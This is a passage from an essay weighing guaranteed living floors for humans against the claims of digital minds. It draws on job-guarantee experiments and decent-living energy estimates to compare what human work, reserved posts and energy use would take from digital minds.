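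The overall benefit is convincing, but the evidence on time structure and social inclusion is weak. Only 43 people answered the questions on these two outcomes, and either gain could be due to chance. The measure of social inclusion is also crude, since it combines the number of new people someone has met in the past month with whether they are in a relationship. Unlike in the refugee camp, there was no clear effect on anxiety or depression, though a sample this small could easily miss an effect.

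The larger problem is that the early group had more money as well as more to do. Nearly a third of the gain in the overall score comes from the item on financial strain. Kasy and Lehner say they couldn't separate the effects of the job from those of the income, though they doubt that an extra €390 a month explains such large benefits. A later comparison, from early 2022, gives their doubt some support. Participants reported incomes only about €136 a month higher than those of unemployed people in nearby towns, but scored 0.13 higher on the benefits of work. However, only about 30 per cent of the people contacted in those towns responded, and those who did may not have been typical.

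The waiting group isn't a perfect comparison either, because its members had begun their training and knew jobs were coming. They already rated their social status higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. The experiment may therefore understate how much a guaranteed job helps someone with no prospect of one.

### From a job to a floor

The refugee experiment is good evidence that a modest job can help people who are poor, displaced and barred from working, in ways that the same amount of money doesn't. The Marienthal results, from a rich country, are consistent with this. Both are much weaker evidence that every human needs meaningful activity, or that a job is the best way to provide it.

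Research on unconditional income supports part of the inference. Kasy and Lehner cite a review of cash transfers in poorer countries, which found small improvements in well-being and mental health, and a recent American study, which found no benefit on the outcomes its researchers had specified in advance. So the weak effect of cash in the camp isn't unusual. But in most of the studies they discuss from rich countries, recipients kept working about as much as before, so these studies provide little evidence about a life in which cash replaces work altogether.

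Work does not always improve health. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a much larger Austrian programme that gave older people temporary guaranteed jobs. Many participants moved to new firms and industries, but the programme had no measurable effect on their health in the short run.

Many retired people live well without paid work. The refugee experiment included nobody over 45, and the Marienthal programme recruited people who were registered as unemployed, so neither shows what a pensioner would gain from a job. Comparing pensioners with workers of the same age wouldn't be enough to show this, because many people retire due to poor health. Pensioners also tend to have a career behind them, and few people think less of them for not having a job. A healthy young woman whom nobody has ever needed may have more in common with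 the refugees than a pensioner does.

Unpaid activity is the most important alternative to paid work for a guaranteed floor, because it doesn't require an employer. The refugees already spent nearly four hours a day socialising, on average, and they also prayed and looked after children. The job still helped them, so free time and company weren't enough. Yet most were willing to do the same job unpaid for another week, so wages weren't essential either, at least for that long.

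A fourth group, given 450 taka a week and a place in a choir or football league, might have shown whether people needed a job or just an organised activity. Hussam and colleagues lean towards the job, because the refugees could have arranged a similar activity for themselves and didn't, which suggests that working for an employer gave the task its value. This is plausible, but football teammates also expect each other to turn up and notice when someone doesn't.

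The evidence therefore supports guaranteeing people the chance to take part in organised, useful activity, whether or not it is a paid job. It doesn't support requiring them to, because people chose to join the refugee experiment and could refuse the jobs in Marienthal. Someone who is happy watching birds alone may gain nothing from a work schedule. Econfip's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a policy brief by Kasy and Lehner on basic income and job guarantees, treats individual autonomy as central to recipients' welfare. A floor could respect this autonomy by offering everyone an income and a place in some activity, and letting them take only the income.

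### Work that a machine could do better

A camera could probably have counted the neighbours more accurately than the refugees did, but the experiment didn't test how they would have felt about the job if they had known a machine was ready to take over. The Marienthal study didn't test this either, so neither shows whether work would still help people in an economy run by digital minds.

There is some reason for optimism, because people evidently don't have to be the best available worker to find a job worthwhile. One 60-year-old participant in Marienthal had made more than 600 unsuccessful job applications. He must have known that employers preferred other people, but he still found it valuable to document Marienthal's history for the local museum. Hussam and colleagues also cite a study of workers in jobs that sociologists had called useless or alienating, 94 per cent of whom considered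 their work meaningful.

But these workers could still believe that they were making things better for someone. Residents of Gramatneusiedl, for example, could pick free vegetables from a public garden that participants had planted. A human who insists on doing a job that a digital mind would otherwise have done may instead make things worse. A nurse could hardly be proud of keeping her post if she learned that her patients recovered more slowly than a digital nurse's. The state could hide this from her, but her satisfaction would then depend on deception, and on Huseby's view such contentment wouldn't be enough.

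A lot depends on whether an activity is valuable mainly for its results or for who is doing it. People still play chess, although computers have long been better at it than any human. A father can enjoy teaching his daughter to swim without being the best teacher available, and she may prefer him to a better one. Friendship, music and learning would also remain worthwhile even if digital minds were better at them. Nursing, engineering and government are harder cases, because other people depend on the results.

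If male refugees benefited from feeling like providers, digital minds could take away that benefit by providing everything. Family members might come to value one another for other reasons, as many already do. But this could take a generation, and people who had built their lives around being useful at work might find it very hard to adjust.

### What human activity would cost digital minds

The activities that machines threaten least also tend to take the least from digital minds. A choir needs a room, and a gardener needs land, seeds and tools. Digital minds give up those resources but can otherwise carry on as before.

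Jobs require more supervision and equipment than cash. Over the whole Marienthal programme, public spending averaged €1,092 a month for each participant, €242 more than the €850 spent on similar people in other towns. The journal version of *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* puts the difference at €237. Some of that money went to participants as higher income, so the activity itself cost less than the full difference.

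Reserved posts can be far more expensive. Suppose that only one worker at a time can fill a post, and that the state reserves it for a human. If H is the number of hours reserved, h is what the human produces in an hour, and d is what a digital mind would produce after paying for its own upkeep, the output forgone is

H × (d − h).

If 1,000 humans each work 7.5 hours a week, as the refugees did, for 50 weeks a year, they work 375,000 hours in total. If a human produces 20 units an hour and a digital mind would produce 100, each hour reserved for a human loses 80 units of output. In the last column of the table, running one digital mind for a year takes 1,000 units.

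| Activity for 1,000 humans | Units forgone each year | Digital minds those units could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening, with 200 units of materials each | 200,000 | 200 |
| Reserved posts, 7.5 hours a week | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Reserved posts, 37.5 hours a week | 150 million | 150,000 |
| Reserved posts, 7.5 hours a week, if digital minds produce 20,000 units an hour | 7.49 billion | 7.49 million |

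With these numbers, part-time reserved posts take 150 times as much from digital minds as gardening does. The last row also shows that the loss grows as digital minds improve, even though the humans don't work more hours.

The loss grows much less as a share of the economy, because better digital minds also produce more in every other post. If there are T hours of such work in total and digital minds would otherwise do all of it, the share forgone is

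(H / T) × (1 − h / d).

The proportional loss of output can never exceed H / T, the fraction of hours reserved for humans. If T is a billion hours, the part-time posts reduce output by 0.03 per cent when digital minds produce 100 units an hour, and by just under 0.0375 per cent when they produce 20,000. A rich digital economy could therefore reserve a small proportion of ordinary posts for humans with little loss of output, however large the gap in ability became.

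The formula fails for posts that many others depend on. If a human has to approve a decision about the power supply, and a million digital minds must stop work for an hour while she thinks it over, the economy loses 100 million units, compared with 80 for an hour in an ordinary reserved post. A human could do much less damage as a teacher, a gardener or a member of a large council than as the only person allowed to sign an order.

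### Posts that digital minds also want

Besides reducing output, reserving jobs for humans could exclude digital minds that might want them. In Austria, Kasy and Lehner found no sign that guaranteed jobs in Marienthal put other people out of work, and Ahammer and colleagues found none in the larger programme. Many of the Marienthal jobs were on new projects, such as the public garden, rather than in existing posts. A state could likewise create work for humans without excluding anyone.

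This is impossible for unique posts, such as head of government. Reserving ordinary jobs for humans may also be unfair if the excluded minds are like ours. An exact emulation of the idle woman's brain would presumably suffer from idleness as much as she does. If refugees became less depressed because someone needed their work, the emulation has the same reason to want a job, and giving every available job to humans would cause it the harm that the floor was meant to prevent.

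Sharing the job would often be better. The refugees benefited from working only 7.5 hours a week, so one post of 37.5 hours could provide that much work for each of five individuals, such as the woman and four emulations. An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 7.5 hours of work in 27 seconds. If the job could be done at that speed, the woman could work nearly all of the 37.5 hours, and each emulation would still experience as much work as she did.

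Sharing doesn't help a digital mind whose owner will keep it running only while it earns its upkeep. Suppose such a mind needs 1,000 units a year, and its owner will delete it if a human takes its job. The mind's claim to keep running seems much stronger than the human's claim to that job. The state could pay the 1,000 units itself or give the human a different activity. If the state could do neither, the mind should keep the job.

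## The energy needed for survival, for decency and for a digital mind

A digital mind that worked for its upkeep would have to pay for electricity. Humans also need energy to grow their food, heat their homes and run their hospitals. We can therefore use energy to compare how much different guaranteed floors for humans would take from digital minds. Unlike a share of total output, this measure doesn't depend on prices in a future economy. On one careful estimate, a decent life takes about twice as much energy as survival. The number of digital minds that the extra energy could run is much less certain, because nobody knows how much power a digital mind would need.

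### What a decent life requires

In 2018, Narasimha Rao and Jihoon Min published a list of the material conditions for a basic decent life, which they called decent living standards. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) explains that each item on the list must meet at least one basic need without stopping other people from meeting theirs. It must also be the only way to meet that need, or the way that people around the world overwhelmingly prefer.

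Besides what keeps a body alive, the list includes the means for social affiliation and political participation, such as internet access and motorised transport, according to *Energy requirements for decent living in India, Brazil and South Africa* (Rao, Min and Mastrucci, 2019). It covers things that make friends and worthwhile work easier to find, but not friends or work themselves.

To turn the list into energy, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues set a level of use for each item and multiplied it by the energy that efficient technology would need. They counted the energy for making things as well as for running them. A fridge, for example, takes 4 gigajoules to make and then uses 0.44 gigajoules a year. If it lasts 14 years and four people share it, each person's part is

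(0.44 + 4/14) / 4 = 0.18 gigajoules a year.

One gigajoule a year is about 32 watts running continuously, so the fridge takes roughly 6 watts per person. *How Much Power Do We Need?* (Frierson, 2026), a textbook chapter that summarises the study, gives the 14-year lifetime and the rounded world averages in the table.

| Category | What it covers | Watts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Food, cooking and refrigeration | 100 |
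| Shelter | 15 square metres each, with heating, cooling and light | 45 |
| Hygiene | 50 litres of water a day, 20 of them heated, and waste management | 50 |
| Health care | Hospitals, medicines and emergency transport | 50 |
| Clothing | 4 kilograms of new clothes a year, and washing | 20 |
| Education | Schools for everyone aged 5 to 19 | 10 |
| Communication | A phone for everyone over ten, a laptop per household, and networks | 20 |
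| Mobility | 5,000 to 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, depending on the country | 100 |
| Other | Power supply infrastructure, shops and freight | 90 |
| Total | | 485 |

The total is 15.3 gigajoules a year of final energy, which is energy as it reaches the user, such as electricity at a socket or petrol in a tank. A survival floor needs only the first four rows, which add up to 245 watts. That is slightly low because it leaves out the freight and power lines that food and medicine depend on, and adding a proportionate share of the "other" row would raise it to about 300 watts. But the hygiene row includes roughly 30 watts for heating water, and people can survive without hot showers, so 245 watts is a reasonable figure.

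Travel and the "other" row account for most of the remaining 240 watts. Schools and communication, which do the most to give people a chance to develop, use only 30 watts together.

### Why the true figure is probably higher

The estimate of 485 watts is for a possible world in 2050. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume that homes that need very little heating or cooling have replaced all of the world's housing, and that everyone has highly efficient appliances and vehicles. They don't ask whether people could afford all this.

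They also assume that people consume modestly. Four people share each home, and cars are light and usually full. Everyone eats about 12 kilograms of meat a year, which Frierson puts at 85 per cent less than people eat in the United States or Australia. Nobody consumes more than this standard, whatever their income. In an unequal society, average energy use would have to be much higher before the poorest people reached 485 watts, unless the state supplied them directly.

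If these assumptions are relaxed to allow smaller households, more meat and more flying, the average rises from 15.3 to about 24 gigajoules a year. With less advanced technology instead, it rises to 26. Both changes together raise it to about 40 gigajoules, or 1,270 watts, and Millward-Hopkins and colleagues consider even this scenario ambitious. They add that such estimates tend to be too low, because researchers are more likely to leave out something essential than to count it twice.

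A more recent paper, *Closing decent living gaps in energy and emissions scenarios* (Kikstra, Daioglou and colleagues, 2025), starts from the transport, buildings and power systems that countries have now. It estimates that decent living standards take 22.3 gigajoules per person a year, or about 700 watts. In most countries the figure is between 17 and 35 gigajoules. The energy needed falls to between 12 and 16 gigajoules by 2040 if governments pursue ambitious climate and development policies, but only to 19 or 20 if current trends continue. So 485 watts is plausible for a world that has rebuilt its infrastructure, but much too low for this one. Rao and Min are among the researchers behind the new estimate, which relies on the same idea of decent living standards. It is therefore a useful check on the energy figure, but a weaker one on whether the list of standards is right.

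The world already uses about twice as much energy as it would take to give everyone these standards. Yet according to Kikstra and colleagues, more than 5 billion people get less energy than they need for their homes, schools and hospitals.

The same standard of living also takes different amounts of energy in different places. Rao and colleagues estimate 11 to 13 gigajoules per person a year in India and 21 to 24 in Brazil, largely because Brazilians depend more on cars. A government should therefore guarantee journeys and warm rooms rather than a fixed amount of energy. Digital minds would then have a reason to help humans build better buses and insulate homes, since each improvement would leave more energy for everyone else.

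### Where well-being stops improving

A higher floor could be set at the point where more energy stops making people's lives better. *Study finds high energy use provides little benefit for health and well-being* (Garthwaite, 2022) describes a Stanford University study of 140 countries between 1971 and 2018. The researchers compared energy use with nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, happiness and food supply. Most measures improved steeply at first and peaked between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year, but air quality kept improving up to 125 gigajoules.

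With 58 or 74 gigajoules per person, depending on how the researchers combined the nine measures, countries could reach 95 per cent of the best performance. The average American used 284.

These figures are for primary energy, which includes the energy lost in power stations and refineries. The world average was 79 gigajoules in 2018, while Kikstra and colleagues put average final energy, the energy that reaches users, at 48 gigajoules in 2020. If about 60 per cent of primary energy reaches users, 58 to 74 gigajoules becomes roughly 35 to 45, or 1,100 to 1,400 watts. The higher figure is about three times the 485 watts of the decent floor, but only twice what a decent life requires with today's infrastructure.

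Rao and colleagues distrust studies that compare whole countries in this way. Such studies often fail to control for income or climate, so they may count energy that people use because they are rich rather than because they need it. The Stanford curve also follows the best performers at each level of energy use, and other countries may need more energy to get the same results. The curve is still good evidence that very high energy use adds little to health or happiness. It is much weaker evidence about flourishing, because people in a country can live long and few infants may die while many people have no worthwhile activity or social standing.

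### From watts to digital minds

If one floor takes F₁ watts per human, a higher floor takes F₂, and a digital mind needs p watts, then the number of digital minds that the extra energy could run is

n = (F₂ − F₁) / p.

The power a digital mind would need, p, is hard to estimate. Shiller uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ computing operations a second. One leading AI chip from 2025 draws 1,000 watts and can perform up to 9 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so in theory it could run nine such minds at about 110 watts each. But Shiller also considers a small language model that needs only 1.4 × 10¹² operations a second. If a mind could be that small, the same chip could run more than 6,000 of them at less than a fifth of a watt each. These figures leave out cooling and assume that the chip always works at full speed, which real chips don't.

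Any single value would be misleading because the range is so wide. The table therefore uses three assumed values of 20 watts, 100 watts and 1 kilowatt per mind. The figures in brackets are totals for 8 billion humans.

| Step | Extra watts per human | Minds at 20 W | Minds at 100 W | Minds at 1 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From nothing to survival | 245 | 12.3 (98 billion) | 2.5 (20 billion) | 0.25 (2.0 billion) |
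| From survival to decency | 240 | 12 (96 billion) | 2.4 (19 billion) | 0.24 (1.9 billion) |
| From decency to the well-being plateau | 915 | 46 (366 billion) | 9.2 (73 billion) | 0.92 (7.3 billion) |

If a digital mind needs a kilowatt, raising four humans from survival to decency takes about as much energy as running one mind. If it needs 20 watts, raising a single human takes as much as running twelve minds. Someone who thinks a digital mind's continued life matters as much as a human's could easily accept shutting down one mind to raise four humans to decency, but reject shutting down twelve to raise one.

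The last row probably exaggerates the final step, because it compares a plateau measured with past technology to a decent floor that assumes the technology of 2050. That technology lowers the decent floor from about 700 watts with today's infrastructure to 485. If the plateau fell in the same proportion, it would be about 960 watts, and the step up from decency would be 475 watts, roughly twice the step from survival to decency.

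Digital minds are also likely to improve in energy efficiency faster than humans. Shiller reports that the energy efficiency of AI chips is improving by around 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a mind that needs 100 watts today would need about 20 in five years. Better insulation and transport can reduce the energy a human needs, but people can't redesign their bodies every year to need less food. A human floor that used the same amount of energy each year would therefore displace more and more potential digital minds.

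### How many minds would want the energy

Whether these numbers matter depends partly on how many digital minds there will be. Shiller's median forecast is 4.8 million in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The average of his 2050 projections is much higher, at 12 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios include enormous numbers of digital minds. His upper estimate is 91 billion.

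If each digital mind used one kilowatt continuously, 1.34 billion of them would use 1.34 terawatts, less than the 1.9 terawatts it would take to raise every human from survival to decency. At 100 watts each, they would use 0.13 terawatts. The upper estimate is 91 billion minds, which at 100 watts each would use 9.1 terawatts, more than twice what a decent floor would take for all 8 billion humans.

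Many digital minds might not run all the time. Shiller expects a virtual friend to be active for about six hours a week, since its user has other things to do. A one-kilowatt mind on that schedule would average 36 watts. Digital researchers and characters in simulated worlds could run day and night, so they might use more energy in total than virtual friends even if there were fewer of them.

Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of digital minds, and that people's interest in them and comfort around them will probably matter more. In his moderate scenario for 2050, a thousandth of the world's AI computing power could run about 23 billion minds at once, each the size of a small language model, which would be ample for the median forecast.

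But the conclusion depends on how little computing a mind can run on. If each mind needed as much as a human brain, the same thousandth of all AI computing power could run only about 32 million of them. Companies would have to devote about 4 per cent to run 1.34 billion at once. Shiller allows for shares as high as 10 per cent, but thinks the share is most likely a thousandth or less.

Electricity might run short before chips do. Shiller calculates that 1 per cent of the world's electricity could power about 10²³ operations a second with today's chips, enough for around 100 million brain-sized minds. He doesn't expect electricity to hold AI back for long, because that much would cost less than $100 billion a year, and rising demand would give companies good reason to build more power stations and more efficient chips.

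These forecasts mostly concern minds that people build to serve human wants. Shiller also considers "free agents" that pursue their own goals, and says that some might reproduce if no law prevented it. His model leaves out that possibility, although it would put the most pressure on a human floor. The median of 1.34 billion should therefore do little to reassure someone who worries about unlimited copying.

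### When a digital mind loses something

Energy that humans use doesn't always come at the expense of digital minds. If customer demand determines how many minds there are, as Shiller expects, cutting human energy use may not lead to more of them. For example, turning off a human's heating won't create another virtual friend if nobody wants one. In that case, raising the floor from survival to decency would take almost nothing from digital minds, even if the table above suggests otherwise.

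Energy may also run short at first and become more plentiful later. Frierson estimates that solar panels on 0.1 per cent of the Earth's surface could supply the just under 5 terawatts needed for 10 billion people to live decently. At that rate, the extra 1.9 terawatts needed to raise everyone from survival to decency would take less than 0.04 per cent of the surface, or about 200,000 square kilometres. This is a large area, but it leaves plenty of room for panels that power digital minds.

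In such a world, the floor would mainly delay digital minds. Suppose 20 terawatts are available beyond what humans need to survive, and this supply grows by 5 per cent a year. If humans take 1.9 terawatts of this, digital minds must wait a little less than two years to have 20 terawatts of their own. If humans take enough to reach the well-being plateau, the wait is about eight years. For minds that nobody has created yet, a later start is a loss only if they have some claim to exist.

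The loss is clearest when the supply is fixed and the minds already exist. An isolated settlement might have 1,000 humans, 10,000 digital minds and a power station that produces 1,245 kilowatts. Each mind needs 100 watts. Human survival would take 245 kilowatts, leaving the 1,000 kilowatts needed to run every mind. A decent floor for the humans would take another 240 kilowatts, so 2,400 minds would have to stop.

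If the settlement can pause those minds until a new power station opens, they lose contact with their friends for a while, and perhaps their jobs, but they can still live as long as they would have otherwise. If their owners delete them instead, they lose the rest of their lives. Providing buses, schools and laptops for 1,000 people would hardly justify deleting them, at least if the minds had as much to lose as a person does.

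A gentler option for the settlement may be to slow every digital mind rather than stop some of them. If speed rises in proportion to power, all 10,000 minds could run on 76 watts each and think about a quarter more slowly. Each mind might hardly notice if everyone it dealt with slowed down too. Sharing shortages this way would make a decent human floor much easier to defend, but it would stop working if copying continued, because every new mind would slow all the others further.

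The table also overstates the loss when energy that people use can't be redirected to digital minds. Some of the energy in a human floor is fuel for vehicles or heat for homes, and much of it is used far from any data centre. If a village gave up its cooking gas, for example, that wouldn't power a digital mind on another continent. Shiller points out that getting power to the right place could be a problem in the near term.

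### What watts leave out

Land could matter far more than electricity. The nutrition row covers the energy for growing, delivering and cooking food, but not the energy in the food itself, which is about 100 watts per person and comes from sunlight falling on fields. Solar panels on those fields would instead supply roughly 10 watts per square metre, on Frierson's figures. If feeding one person takes 2,000 square metres (an illustrative assumption), the same land could generate about 20 kilowatts, enough to run 200 digital minds at 100 watts each.

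This hardly matters while there is empty land for panels. But if digital minds ever needed all of it, keeping a human alive would deprive them of about 80 times the 245 watts. Both floors include the same food, so moving from survival to decency would add only about 1 per cent to the total, ignoring the land under roads and schools. A severe shortage of land would therefore be an argument against having many humans, but only a weak argument for giving those who exist a worse life.

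Materials could run short as well. Rob Jackson, who led the Stanford study, says giving everyone as much energy as Americans use could have catastrophic environmental consequences even if it all came from renewable sources, because of the land and materials involved.

Measuring needs in watts also leaves out most of the care that people need. Rao and Min's list sets minimum numbers of doctors and teachers, but Millward-Hopkins and colleagues converted these into floor space for hospitals and schools, which is why education takes only 10 watts. If humans do the teaching and nursing, the extra energy is small, because they have to eat whether or not they work. Digital minds doing the same work would need extra power. One digital carer for each human, running constantly on 100 watts, would use twice as much as the whole health care row. The carer might also have better uses for its time, which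 the energy figures don't count.

Some of the things a flourishing floor protects take hardly any energy to provide. A woman with 485 watts has access to a school, a phone and a bus to town, but she could still have no work and be ignored. Giving her a vote or a hearing would use almost no electricity. Reserving a job for her might not use much either, although it could exclude a digital mind that wanted the job. Energy is therefore a much better measure of the material parts of a floor than of its social parts.

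What counts as decent may also change as others get richer. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that many items on the list are specific to our time. If taking part in public life required a digital assistant that used a kilowatt around the clock, the decent floor would triple to about 1,485 watts.

Finally, a total in watts doesn't show who can wait for energy. A digital mind could be paused for a dark winter and resume in spring without experiencing a gap. A human has to eat all winter, and a child who misses several years of school can't postpone her childhood until the power comes back. When a shortage is temporary, there is a good case for supplying humans first, including their schools, as long as someone makes sure the paused minds start again.
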